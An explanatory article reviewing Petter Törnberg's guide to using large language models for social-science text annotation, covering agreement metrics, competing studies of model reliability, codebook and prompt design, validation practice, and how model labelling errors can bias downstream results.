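# Petter Törnberg's best practices for text annotation with large language models

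## Text annotation and the dispute over using language models for it

*Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) is a methods guide by Petter Törnberg, a computational social scientist at the University of Amsterdam. It gives nine recommendations for researchers who want to use a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to sort texts into categories. Social scientists have long done this sorting by hand, and they disagree about how much of it a model can do.

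Text annotation, or coding, means assigning each text in a collection a label or score for a concept, such as "populist" or "not populist". A researcher might want to know, for example, whether parliamentary speeches have become more populist over forty years. No archive records how populist a speech was, so somebody has to read the speeches and label them. The researcher then uses the labels as data in a statistical test or estimate, called the downstream analysis. Researchers can also use labels to train a supervised classifier, a program that learns one labelling task from examples that people have labelled.

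*ChatGPT outperforms crowd workers for text-annotation tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) describes the two main ways researchers got labels until recently. They could train coders, often research assistants, who tend to do good work but are expensive. Or they could pay crowd workers on a platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are much cheaper but whose work is often not good enough for complicated tasks.

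Either way, the coders need a codebook of written definitions, examples and rules for unclear cases, because ordinary words are too loose. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, give the example of "protest". The Crowd Counting Consortium, which tracks protests in the United States, includes rallies in support of a person or issue, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes gatherings in support of a person or policy. A coder who relies on the everyday meaning may produce numbers that fit neither project. The rules can be quite specific. One dataset on political violence in Pakistan does not count students fighting the police as a riot, because it defines a riot as a clash in which neither side is a state force.

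### Measuring agreement and performance

Because most projects have no answer key for their texts, researchers check labels indirectly, by testing whether different people who follow the same codebook arrive at the same ones. *Inter-annotator Agreement* (Artstein, 2017) describes the usual process, in which researchers write guidelines, have several coders label the same sample independently, study where they differ, revise the guidelines, and repeat until agreement is high enough to start on the full collection. Agreement is necessary for correct labels but does not guarantee them, since two coders can make the same mistake.

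Counting how often coders agree is a poor measure when the thing they are looking for is rare. Artstein's example is a text of over 19,000 tokens (roughly, words), of which about 200 belong to passages on the renaming of genes. Two coders who each marked a completely different 200 would still agree on 98% of the text. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this kind of accidental agreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

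Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the labels the coders assigned would differ. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they do no better than chance. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through a case with two coders, Meg and Owen, who label ten items 0 or 1. They agree on six items, so the observed disagreement is 40%. Because 14 of their 20 labels are zeros, two labels drawn at random would differ about 44% of the time, which is only slightly more often than the coders disagreed, and alpha is 0.095. Computational linguists mostly treat values above 0.8 as reliable and accept somewhat lower ones in some circumstances.

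When there is an answer key, or a set of human labels that serves as one, other measures apply. Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. It has the same weakness as raw agreement: if 90% of the texts belong to one category, a coder who puts everything in that category scores 90%. Researchers therefore also look at a single label, say "populist", and ask two things about it. Precision is the share of texts labelled populist that really are populist. Recall is the share of the truly populist texts that the coder found. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

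F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. With precision of 0.9 and recall of 0.1, F1 is 0.18, while the ordinary average is 0.5. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for all the labels in a task.

### Labels from instructions alone

A supervised classifier must be trained on hundreds or thousands of labelled texts. A large language model can work from a prompt, a plain-language instruction that can be much the same as the one a researcher would give a research assistant. Prompting with instructions alone is called zero-shot, and adding a few labelled examples makes it few-shot.

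Gilardi and colleagues ran an early test of this on 6,183 tweets and news articles, giving ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and crowd workers the codebooks they had written for their research assistants. ChatGPT's accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher than the crowd workers' on average, and each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. They measured accuracy as agreement with the research assistants, using only texts on which two assistants had agreed, which probably excluded some of the hardest cases. Two runs of ChatGPT also gave the same label more often (91% to 97% of the time, depending on the settings) than two research assistants did (79%), though a model that repeats the same mistake also scores well on this measure.

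### The party-guessing experiment

Törnberg went further than other early studies by comparing a model with experts and checking the answers against the senators' actual party instead of coders' labels. In April 2023, Törnberg's *ChatGPT-4 Outperforms Experts and Crowd Workers in Annotating Political Twitter Messages* reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 was better than two political scientists at telling from a single tweet whether an American senator was a Democrat or a Republican. The journal version, *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, appeared online in September 2024 and extended the test to politicians in 11 countries.

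For each country, Törnberg randomly sampled 250 tweets from each of the two largest parties in parliament, or 100 per party in Sweden, New Zealand and Poland, where fewer were available. The tweets all came from the run-up to an election, and he removed replies, shared posts, tweets with links and tweets under 100 characters. He gave GPT-4 a short zero-shot prompt that named the country, the election and the two parties and asked for an educated guess at the writer's party. Because party membership is on record, each guess could be scored as right or wrong.

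Törnberg compared GPT-4 with two supervised classifiers, each trained on 5,000 other tweets per party: a Naive Bayes model, which uses how often each word occurs in each party's tweets, and BERT, a smaller language model that takes context into account. For the American tweets, the comparison also included three researchers with doctorates in political science or related fields, and ten crowd workers per tweet. In a trial run with looser screening, the crowd workers' accuracy had been indistinguishable from guessing, so Törnberg admitted only workers with Amazon's top qualification and excluded anyone who failed a control question.

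| Coder | Accuracy on the 500 US tweets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.934 |
| Experts, majority vote | 0.860 |
| Crowd workers, most common answer | 0.854 |
| Experts, average | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.808 |
| Crowd workers, average | 0.804 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.792 |

The gap between GPT-4 and the experts' majority vote amounts to 37 tweets out of 500, and it is statistically significant.

Törnberg then examined the errors. Both supervised classifiers mislabelled a tweet that called an event held by Vice President Pence a "superspreader event", which hardly any Republican would have written in 2020. GPT-4 got cases like this right, and it was never wrong on a tweet where the human coders agreed on the correct party. Sometimes it was right when most of the human coders were wrong. One politician wrote that Down Syndrome Awareness Month helps people see the vital role that individuals with the condition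 play in their communities. Two of the three experts and eight of the ten crowd workers guessed a Democrat, probably, Törnberg thinks, because they associate Democrats with the rights of minorities. GPT-4 correctly answered Republican. When asked why, it connected the message to the party's opposition to abortion. Törnberg warns that such an explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact and may not describe how the model reached its answer. This is also only one tweet, and a random guess between the two parties would be right half the time.

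The experiment is more limited than its title suggests. It covers one task, with two possible answers in equal numbers, and Törnberg notes that the result may not carry over to other tasks. Outside the United States, GPT-4 had the highest accuracy in every country, but its lead over the supervised classifiers was not always statistically significant. In the abstract, Törnberg places GPT-4 ahead of human coders "across all languages and country contexts", but people labelled only the American tweets. The BERT comparison abroad is also in some doubt, because the only version of BERT that the paper names is one that Google trained on English text. If Törnberg also used it for Polish and Turkish tweets, it was at a disadvantage there.

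The experiment still shows that a model with no task-specific training outperformed experts, as measured against an objective answer key, on a task that requires political background knowledge.

### The case that chatbots are unreliable

In November 2023 a group at Aarhus University came to nearly the opposite conclusion. *Chatbots Are Not Reliable Text Annotators* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues, 2023) used 2,900 tweets from American news organisations and two yes-or-no questions. The first was whether a tweet had political content, such as a reference to a candidate, an election or a law. The second was whether it contained an "exemplar", a term from communication research for a person who appears in a news story to illustrate it. The codebook counted anyone mentioned in relation to the story, including people who only comment on it. For example, a tweet about two men rescued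 after 29 days at sea has exemplars, but one about Christmas trees for soldiers does not.

The Aarhus group deliberately chose one familiar concept, political content, and one that few people use, exemplars. Their student coders reached an alpha of 0.74 on political content and 0.80 on exemplars before labelling the rest. Supervised classifiers trained on these labels had F1 scores of 0.83 or higher. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several publicly downloadable models did worse, and their scores varied unpredictably with the task, the wording of the prompt and the presence of examples. Because of these results, and because ChatGPT was a closed model available only through its owner's service, the group advised against using it for serious annotation in social science.

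The peer-reviewed version, *Are chatbots reliable text annotators?* (2025, in PNAS Nexus), is milder. It answers the title question with "Sometimes" and advises "caution". Its human labels are also better. Three assistants labelled all 1,000 tweets for each task, with an alpha of 0.86 for political content and 0.84 for exemplars, and an expert settled the remaining disagreements. The group tested the language models on 200 tweets from each set. On political content, GPT-4 now matched the best supervised classifier, DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT. On exemplars, no model came close to DistilBERT. With a generic zero-shot prompt, GPT-4's recall fell as low as 0.1, meaning it missed about nine in ten of the tweets it should have found.

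I think the strongest point in the Aarhus case is the gap between two tasks that look equally simple, rather than the low figure.

A researcher satisfied with GPT-4's results on political content would have had no warning of its problems with exemplars. Agreement among the coders would not have revealed the problems either, since it was almost the same for both.

### How both results can hold

In 2023 the Aarhus group suggested that part of the conflict with earlier, more positive studies arose because those studies relied on accuracy, which overstates a coder's performance when one category dominates. That may apply to Gilardi and colleagues, but it does not apply to Törnberg, whose sample was half Democrat and half Republican and whose macro F1 for GPT-4 was 0.934, the same as its accuracy.

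The answer keys also differ. Törnberg notes that when human labels are the key, a classifier trained on labels by the same coders has an advantage, because it learns to reproduce their errors. This is a reasonable objection to the Aarhus comparison, but it cannot explain much of a recall of 0.1, because coders who agree at 0.84 and have an expert to settle their disputes do not make that many errors.

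The difference in concepts is a better explanation. "Republican" and "Democrat" mean the same thing to Törnberg, to the senators and to the millions of people whose writing went into GPT-4's training, but "exemplar" in the Aarhus codebook does not have its ordinary English meaning. Halterman and Keith warn that a model may label texts using the meaning of a concept it learned in training instead of the researcher's definition, sometimes even when the prompt includes the full codebook. The supplement by Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues shows that the generic prompt in the Aarhus test left out the codebook's definition, listing only the category names and asking for the best fit. GPT-4 therefore got its worst score when it had to infer what the researchers meant, which no research assistant had to do. Prompts with definitions generally helped, but only a little and not consistently, so the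 missing definition does not fully explain the low score.

Other studies fit the view that performance depends on the task. In Gilardi and colleagues' results, accuracy ranged from 59% to 83% across four sets of texts, even on the simple question of whether a text was relevant. Performance still varies in more recent work. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language in TED talks, models came closer to a senior researcher's labels than trainee linguists did on some categories, but agreement was moderate at best for both.

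It is less clear whether one can predict which tasks models will do well. Models tend to do better where people agree more. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.61 between human agreement on features of rituals and the models' F1 scores, and Gilardi and colleagues found a weaker one of 0.46. But the exemplar task is a counterexample, because trained people can agree very well on a definition that a model has not learned.

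### Törnberg's middle position

In his guide, Törnberg cites his own experiment and the Aarhus preprint, and concludes that nobody can know beforehand how well a model will do on a given task. He calls the field "something of an academic Wild West", in which some scholars welcome the models too uncritically and others reject them. He accepts most of what the critics say, that the models are opaque, subjective, possibly biased and prone to misunderstanding, but adds that much of this is true of human coders as well. Social scientists kept using human coders and built procedures to reveal disagreements and test reliability, and Törnberg wants models to go through the same kind of procedure. He argues that researchers should "structure, direct and formalize their use" while remaining conscious of the models' weaknesses.

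Törnberg posted the guide as a preprint in February 2024, and the journal Sociologica published a revised version that October. He wrote it for researchers who want to use language models rigorously and for reviewers who have to judge the results.

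## The coding procedure and the prompt

Törnberg adds the model as one more coder to the human coders' usual cycle of labelling, discussion and revision, so the researcher develops the codebook and the prompt together. He calls his steps an example that projects can adapt, and illustrates them with his own work on populism in political speech.

### Defining the concept and coding a first set

Törnberg recommends that researchers define the concept in writing before looking at any model output, because a researcher with only a vague idea of populism can easily end up adopting the model's. He took his definition of populism from the political scientist Cas Mudde, who describes it as an ideology that sets "the pure people" against "the corrupt elite" and holds that politics should express the people's general will.

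Törnberg (2023), in *How to use Large Language Models for Text Analysis*, shows how he turned this definition into a prompt. He asked GPT-4 to score each speech from 0 to 2 and told it that a populist text must both treat the people as a single community and describe the elite as a whole in negative terms. He ruled out appeals to one class, region or ethnic group, as well as criticism of particular members of an elite.

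Next, human coders label a small, representative set of texts, and the model labels the same set. The researcher measures agreement among the humans and between the humans and the model. Agreement among the humans shows how much agreement to expect from the model. If trained coders reach an alpha of only 0.5 with each other, the researcher probably needs to revise the codebook before concluding that the model is at fault.

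For the how-to guide, Törnberg skipped the human coding and used the Global Populism Database, a collection of political leaders' speeches that trained coders had already scored. On the first attempt, agreement between GPT-4's scores and the database's had an alpha of 0.635, compared with 0.827 among the coders. The comparison was somewhat unfair to GPT-4 because the coders had compared results and settled their differences, and because Törnberg had to adapt his prompt from a related manual when the database did not include the coders' instructions.

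### Learning from disagreements

The researcher then reads the texts on which the coders disagreed with each other or with the model, and compares their reasons. In the preprint of the guide, Törnberg explains that the researcher gets the model's reasons by resending the original question with the model's answer and asking it to justify that answer. He adds that some open models give poor justifications.

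One of the largest disagreements in the populism data was over a speech by the Italian prime minister Silvio Berlusconi, which had a human score of 1.0 and a GPT-4 score of 0. The speech honoured Italian soldiers who had fought the Nazis and called for unity across ethnic and religious groups. Törnberg read it and thought GPT-4's score was reasonable, because he found it far-fetched to count support for resistance to the Nazis as populism.

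Because of cases like this, he does not treat the human labels as the truth at this stage and calls the process "mutual learning". In the populism project described in his later guide, comparing the human coders with each other revealed borderline cases that the codebook had to spell out. Comparing the coders with the model revealed several more points that they had taken for granted because they shared a cultural background.

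The risk is that coders defer to the model. In the preprint, Törnberg only advised them not to be overly swayed, but in the published guide he reports that such deference has been a problem in several projects, because models can give "highly convincing explanations". As in the party-guessing experiment, an explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact, though Törnberg notes that people's accounts of their own decisions may be no better. If coders change their labels to match the model's, agreement goes up whether or not the labels have improved.

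The written definition offers some protection, because a coder can be asked to justify any change to a label from the definition alone. The change in the Berlusconi case can be justified this way, since the definition requires hostility to the elite and Törnberg describes a speech about soldiers and national unity.

### Revising the codebook

After studying the disagreements, the researcher revises the codebook, the prompt or both. Törnberg leaves the choice to judgement. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, offer a more exact procedure, in which a reviewer takes each recurring error, reads five to ten affected texts alongside the codebook, and decides who or what is at fault:

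- If the written rule clearly supports the human label, the model made a mistake.
- If the rule clearly supports the model's label, or similar texts have different human labels, the human labels need another look.
- If the rule is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory, the researcher rewrites it.
- If the definition of the concept does not settle the case at all, the researcher faces a decision about the concept itself, which better wording cannot make.

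Tai and Li applied this to two published codebooks, one for political violence in Pakistan and one for how politicians claim credit or shift blame after European Union summits. With Meta's Llama 3.3 as the coder, rewriting the faulty entries reduced the targeted errors on texts not used in the diagnosis. When they repeated the test with Google's Gemma, only some of the revisions helped.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 13 models with three doctoral students and 165 crowd workers on tasks from 14 political science papers. The models and the students disagreed mostly on texts that also divided the students, and clarifying a vague codebook reduced disagreement among the humans and among the more capable models. A researcher who cannot afford many human coders could therefore run several models and use their disagreements to choose which texts to read.

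But revising a definition helps only if the model follows it. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by attaching each definition in a codebook to the wrong label, so that the definition of one kind of protest might appear under the name of another. A model that follows the definitions should then switch labels. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, switched for only 11% of news reports on protests and kept the original label for 56%. For sentences from party manifestos, the figures were 3% and 30%, and most of the other answers matched neither label.

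This is a harsh test, because a researcher who clarifies a borderline case does not usually ask the model to call a march a rally. Mistral-7B is also weak by current standards, and Tai and Li got better results with a model about ten times its size. Still, a revision may not work, so it is wise to check it by running the new version on the texts that led to the change. Researchers can also avoid labels whose everyday meaning conflicts with the definition.

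The team repeats the cycle until the model agrees with the humans about as much as they agree with each other. If instructions alone are not enough, Törnberg suggests adding a few labelled examples and, if that fails, fine-tuning the model, or training it further on labelled texts. The team measures the model's final performance only after this, on a validation set that nobody has used to improve the prompt.

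### What the prompt codebook records

Törnberg recommends keeping a "prompt codebook" that contains the usual guidelines for human coders along with the full prompt, the model and its settings. The codebook has to name the model because a prompt that works for one model may give different results with another, even one of similar size. Anyone who fine-tunes a model should also provide the training data. In the populism project, the prompt codebook was an ordinary codebook with an extra section at the end.

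The coding procedure and the prompt should let other researchers reproduce both the human labels and the model's. Törnberg holds that any coder, human or model, should be able to label a text from the codebook alone with minimal disagreement. A published codebook can fall short of this standard. Tai and Li report that the team behind the credit-claiming codebook reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training, while independent coders who worked from the published version reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably settled many cases in discussion without writing the answers down, so a model given only the codebook would lack those answers, as the independent coders did.

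### Writing the prompt

The following prompt for the populism task applies most of Törnberg's rules:

```
You will read one paragraph from a speech in a national parliament.

Is the paragraph populist? To count, it must both present ordinary people as one group with a common will and present the elite as a whole as corrupt or self-serving. Criticism of a single party, minister or company is not enough.

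Choose one label:
Not populist
Populist
Unclear

Reply in JSON, giving the evidence before the label:
{"evidence": "short quotation or none", "label": "your choice"}

Paragraph: [TEXT]
```

Törnberg recommends that a prompt give the context first, then the question, then the constraints on the answer, because the text near the end of a prompt has the most influence on what a model produces. He suggests lists for complicated instructions so that the model does not skip a condition. He also advises keeping prompts fairly short. Detail can improve accuracy, but performance can fall as a prompt grows, and the researcher pays to send the whole prompt with every text.

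Listing the permitted labels, each on its own line, lets the model choose from a fixed set instead of inventing its own wording. Törnberg recommends putting them in alphabetical order so that the answer is the most probable token. Alphabetical order does little to achieve this, and his own sample prompt lists "Yes", "No" and "Uncertain", which is not alphabetical. JSON, a standard format for structured data, is useful when the answer has more than one part, because a program can easily separate the parts and models are trained on a lot of it.

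The "Unclear" label follows Törnberg's advice to include an "I don't know" option. Without one, the model has to pick a label even when the text doesn't support any, and the choice may be close to random. In his party-guessing prompt, Törnberg instead told GPT-4 to "just make your best guess" if a tweet did not contain enough information, even though he considered many of the tweets, such as birthday wishes to staff, nearly impossible to place. That made sense in an experiment that scored every guess, but in most projects a forced guess hides the texts that need a human reader. With an "Unclear" option, the researcher still has to decide what to do with the texts given that label, and dropping them can distort the results if they differ from the rest.

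For certain tasks, Törnberg also suggests chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking the model to reason in steps before it answers. The sample prompt does this in a limited way by asking for evidence before the label. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so a justification that comes after the label, as in Törnberg's own sample, cannot affect the choice of label.

### Testing examples, personas and step-by-step reasoning

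McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested several popular prompting tips on six open-weight models. The models labelled speakers' approval in European Union council debates, the tone of American economic news, the topics of New Zealand parliamentary speeches, and how close or distant the effects of climate change seem in sentences from the European Parliament. The team took the definitions and examples from codebooks and fixed them before the test.

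One study compared a standard prompt with one that began by telling the model it was an expert political scientist and another that told it to think step by step. Both techniques had erratic effects. On the climate task, Llama 3.1's F1 score fell from 0.57 to 0.23 with the expert persona but rose to 0.64 with step-by-step reasoning. Adding examples to the standard prompt raised DeepSeek R1's score on the climate task from 0.39 to 0.68, but it lowered the average scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two best models without examples, by about 0.04 and 0.03.

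The F1 scores exaggerate some of these effects. When DeepSeek R1's F1 on the climate task rose from 0.39 to 0.68, its accuracy fell slightly, from 0.948 to 0.937, and its alpha hardly changed. On the economic news task, step-by-step reasoning cut the model's F1 from 0.713 to 0.474, but its accuracy fell only from 0.729 to 0.719. McLaren and colleagues suggest that the longer reasoning made the model second-guess correct answers, but that would have lowered accuracy much more. The new F1 is almost exactly two thirds of the old one, as it would be if a few replies fell outside the two permitted labels and the scoring program averaged in a third label with an F1 of zero. If so, part of the variation comes from badly formatted replies, which a researcher can detect and request again.

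With the persona, Llama 3.1's accuracy fell from 0.787 to 0.706 and its alpha from 0.33 to 0.19, though the drop is less dramatic than it looks.

McLaren and colleagues' main conclusion still holds under a different measure. Across the 24 combinations of model and task, the persona raised alpha in 15 and step-by-step reasoning raised it in 17, but the average gain was only about 0.01 for each. The team ran each combination once, at settings that allow more randomness than Törnberg recommends, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. These results give little reason to use either technique routinely.

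Törnberg says that examples are "often beneficial", but his coding procedure adds them only when instructions alone give inadequate results. McLaren and colleagues cite his guide for the advice to add examples and argue against a "blanket recommendation" to do so, which he does not make. Their own advice is nearly the same as his, since they tell researchers to skip examples if performance is already satisfactory. Törnberg is equally cautious about step-by-step reasoning. The persona result counts more against his guide, because he lists a role such as "expert annotator" as a possible part of the context and his sample prompt opens with one. He never claims that a role improves accuracy, but these results give no good reason to include one.

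The choice of examples may explain part of the disagreement. Mishra and colleagues searched a large labelled collection for the examples most similar to each new text. For Mistral-7B, this raised F1 from 0.55 to 0.77 on political violence and from 0.40 to 0.55 on manifestos, whereas random examples lowered the score in every comparison. A simple program that assigned the most common label among the similar examples achieved most of this improvement without a language model. However, researchers who use a language model because they have few labelled texts will not have such a collection to search.

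### The order of decisions

McLaren and colleagues propose a workflow that starts with the budget and hardware. The researcher then tries a few affordable models on a few hundred human-labelled texts, using a standard prompt without examples, and keeps the best one. Next, the researcher adds examples if the results show they are needed, and changes the prompt style last. The steps follow this order because the choice of model made the largest difference, with average F1 scores more than 0.15 apart, while prompt style made little difference on average.

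Törnberg also begins with the model, but he asks researchers to justify their choice by factors such as reproducibility, privacy and language, and suggests using published benchmarks as a guide to performance. McLaren and colleagues advise against relying on benchmarks because a different model came first on each of their four tasks. They have the better case, and their advice fits Törnberg's own view that nobody can predict how well a model will do on a new task.

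However, their workflow can eliminate a model too early, especially if the researcher looks only at F1. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest F1 of the six models on the climate task without examples, so a researcher using only that measure would have dropped it. Yet it already had the highest accuracy and alpha, and with examples and a persona its F1 rose to 0.74, above the score of the model that the researcher would have chosen in the first round. Comparing two or three measures and reading some of the errors would reduce this risk.

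The two guides also differ on whether the model should get the same instructions as the human coders. Törnberg thinks the instructions should generally be similar but that separate versions usually work better. McLaren and colleagues recommend giving both the same codebook, unchanged, when the aim is to compare humans and models directly. This keeps the comparison fair and removes the temptation to adjust the prompt until the model scores well.

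That is a sensible choice for a comparison, although the same text does not always give humans and models the same information. Alpha fell from 0.78 to 0.43 on the credit-claiming codebook, which suggests how much trained coders may know that the codebook leaves out. For a project that mainly needs good labels, Törnberg's approach is more practical, as long as the two versions differ only in format and layout. If the definitions also differ, the humans and the model are not measuring the same concept, and their agreement is hard to interpret.

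## Whether checking against human labels is enough

Törnberg regards validation, the final comparison with human labels, as the most important step. He wants it repeated for every combination of prompt, settings and data. Later researchers agree that this check is necessary but doubt how much a good score proves. A model's labels can match the human labels on nearly every text and still lead to a wrong result in the downstream analysis.

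### Törnberg's validation rules

The validation set has to stay untouched until the prompt is final. Someone who tries twenty prompts on the same 200 texts and keeps the best one will overestimate its performance, because it scored best partly by luck. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, add that researchers should decide in advance how much agreement their study needs. Otherwise they may accept whatever the model achieves.

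Törnberg sets a practical minimum of 20 to 30 texts per category. That is enough to expose a very bad model but not to distinguish a good one from a mediocre one. If a model finds 24 of 30 populist texts, its recall is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion) is about 63% to 90%. If it finds 240 of 300, the interval narrows to about 75% to 84%.

Rare categories make the minimum hard to reach. If 5% of speeches are populist, a random sample needs about 600 speeches to include 30 populist ones. Fang and colleagues recommend a validation set with a similar number of texts in each category, which saves work but makes precision look too high. Suppose a model finds 90% of populist speeches and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Its precision is 90% in a set that is half populist, but only 32% in the full collection. The researcher therefore has to weight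 the results to match the mix of categories in the full collection.

The choice of measure matters for the same reason. Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, exposes a model that reaches 90% accuracy just by putting every text in the largest category:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If human coders choose one category nine times in ten and a model always chooses it, the model agrees with them 90% of the time. Chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is zero. Törnberg advises researchers to combine several measures and to explain why they suit the data.

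Törnberg also suggests comparing the model's score with human performance. Guessing an author's gender from a short text is nearly impossible, for instance, so a low score may be the best anyone can achieve. The comparison is less useful for predicting success, because models can fail at tasks on which people agree, as they did on the Aarhus exemplar task. In Fang and colleagues' main example, four annotators with PhD-level expertise had an agreement above 0.85, but this doesn't justify their conclusion that a model should do about as well.

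Researchers should validate each language or cultural group separately and read the model's errors. Close agreement with human labels does not show that the model applies the codebook. Mishra and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning made models reproduce a dataset's original labels more consistently but did not reliably make them follow the definitions.

### How accurate labels can distort a result

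Törnberg shows why researchers should read the model's errors with an example in which 10% of the texts describe a minority and the model mislabels 30% of those. The overall error rate is only 3%, which many researchers would accept. To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose a study of hostile language has 1,000 texts, 100 of them about the minority, and 10% of the texts about each group are hostile. Suppose also that the model's only errors are labeling 30 harmless texts about the minority as hostile. It would then label 40% of the texts about the minority as hostile, compared with 10% of the other texts.

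| Texts | Number | Truly hostile | Labelled hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the minority | 100 | 10 | 40 |
| About everyone else | 900 | 90 | 90 |

Accuracy is 97%, the F1 score for hostility is 0.87 and alpha is 0.85, so the model passes on every common measure. Yet the researcher would report that 40% of texts about the minority are hostile, compared with 10% of other texts, even though the true rates are the same.

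Researchers who follow Törnberg's rules can catch this. A random validation set of 200 texts would contain about six errors, all about the minority, and anyone who read them would probably notice the pattern. It would be harder to see if the errors were more mixed or the researcher did not think to check the relevant group.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a drug causes side effects, with a true effect of 1.0. A coder who mislabelled 15% of patient records at random produced an estimate of 0.62. A coder with 93.6% accuracy who mostly missed side effects among treated patients produced 0.37, and one with 93.8% accuracy who mostly missed them among untreated patients produced 1.43. Both of the more accurate coders distorted the result more than the random one did, and in opposite directions. Researchers therefore need to know whether the errors are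 related to the things they want to compare, which an overall accuracy score cannot show.

### How often model labels lead to wrong conclusions

In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger, Urman and colleagues (2025) provide the broadest evidence that validation falls short. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from published social science with 18 models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test with human labels and again with a model's labels, and counted the model's result as wrong if it showed a difference absent from the human labels, missed one present in them, or reversed its direction.

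The rate of wrong conclusions was about 31% for the best models, including GPT-4o, and about 50% for the smallest. Each figure is the average of two error rates. With GPT-4o, the tests found a false difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and missed or reversed 36% of the differences that the human labels showed.

The 31% includes tasks on which the models did badly, with average F1 scores as low as about 0.2. Törnberg's rules would have excluded many of those tasks, so the figure does not measure the risk that remains after a model passes validation. It also counts results that move from just below the usual threshold for statistical significance to just above it, and wrong conclusions were most common near that threshold. Human coding on a realistic budget also leads to wrong conclusions, at a rate of about 20% when Baumann and colleagues used only 1,000 human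 labels per task.

They report wrong conclusions from configurations with high scores, but one of their most striking cases is weaker evidence than it looks. On a task about whether essays mention being a housewife, some configurations had an F1 of 0.93 and a 50% rate of wrong conclusions. This was a weighted F1, which gives larger categories more influence. A model that put every essay in one category, when 95% belonged there, would score 0.93. It would miss every real difference and never report a false one, so its rate of wrong conclusions would be exactly 50%. If something like this happened, Cohen's kappa would have revealed it. Törnberg lists weighted F1 among the suitable measures, so researchers who follow his guide should not rely on weighted F1 alone.

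GPT-4o's labels produced false differences in 26% of the cases without a real difference, compared with only 8% for random labels. At least some of the model's errors therefore probably depended on which group a text belonged to, as in the minority example.

### Prompts, model choice and newer tests

Baumann and colleagues also examined what predicts wrong conclusions. Their statistical model explained only 15% of the variance, and the prompt's level of detail and use of examples accounted for under 1% of that explained share. Yet by picking the right combination of language model and prompt, they could produce a false difference in 94% of the cases where no real difference existed, or 70% if they used only the seven best language models.

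These findings are compatible, since a particular wording can change a particular result even though no style of prompt is generally safer. Carlson and Burbano (2024) likewise report in *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research* that changes to prompts can significantly affect downstream analyses. Because a researcher can try dozens of prompts in an afternoon, Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the configurations before the analysis and reporting every one tested.

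Tests with newer models suggest that the choice of model matters more than prompt wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three models judge the safety of 141 replies from chatbots such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average rating. Prompt wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%, and its differing effects on the judges accounted for another 12.4%. Labelling more texts shrinks the usual margin of error but does not reduce the uncertainty from using one judge. In Messing's safety and ideology tests, ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% too small.

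Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, used three frontier models to rate how exposed the same job tasks are to AI. The highest average rating was 3.6 times the lowest. Depending on the model, an estimate for American counties was either negative and statistically significant or positive and insignificant. The choice of model therefore affects the results, but this comparison doesn't show which model was right.

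Yang and Wang also reran two published studies with eight models. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils, human scores of the children's essays gave an effect of 0.44, while the models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. The model that agreed best with the human scores in validation did not give the estimate closest to the original result.

The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more than it blames them for bad news. Labels from two models reproduced this pattern, and labels from two others reversed it. Validation would have given a clear warning here, because every model disagreed with the original crowd workers on at least 29% of the news items. The literacy trial is therefore better evidence that validation can miss a problem.

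### Correcting an estimate with human labels

Human labels can do more than test a model. If the researcher draws the human-labelled texts at random, they also show how far the model's labels shift the result, and the researcher can subtract that shift:

corrected estimate = model's estimate for all texts + average of (human label − model label) in the random sample

Suppose a model labels 20% of 10,000 texts as hostile. In a random sample of 500, the model labels 110 hostile and the human coders 75, so the model's figure is seven percentage points too high. Subtracting seven points from 20% gives a corrected estimate of 13% for the whole collection. To compare groups, the researcher can make the same correction within each group. More advanced methods apply the correction to regression and let the researcher sample some texts more often than others, as long as every text had a known chance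 of selection, which rules out a set of difficult cases picked by hand.

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty. If the model wrongly flagged 45 of the 500 texts and missed 10, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of about 3.1 points, so adding the model's 10,000 labels narrows it very little. If the model had made only 10 errors, the margin would be about 1.2 points.

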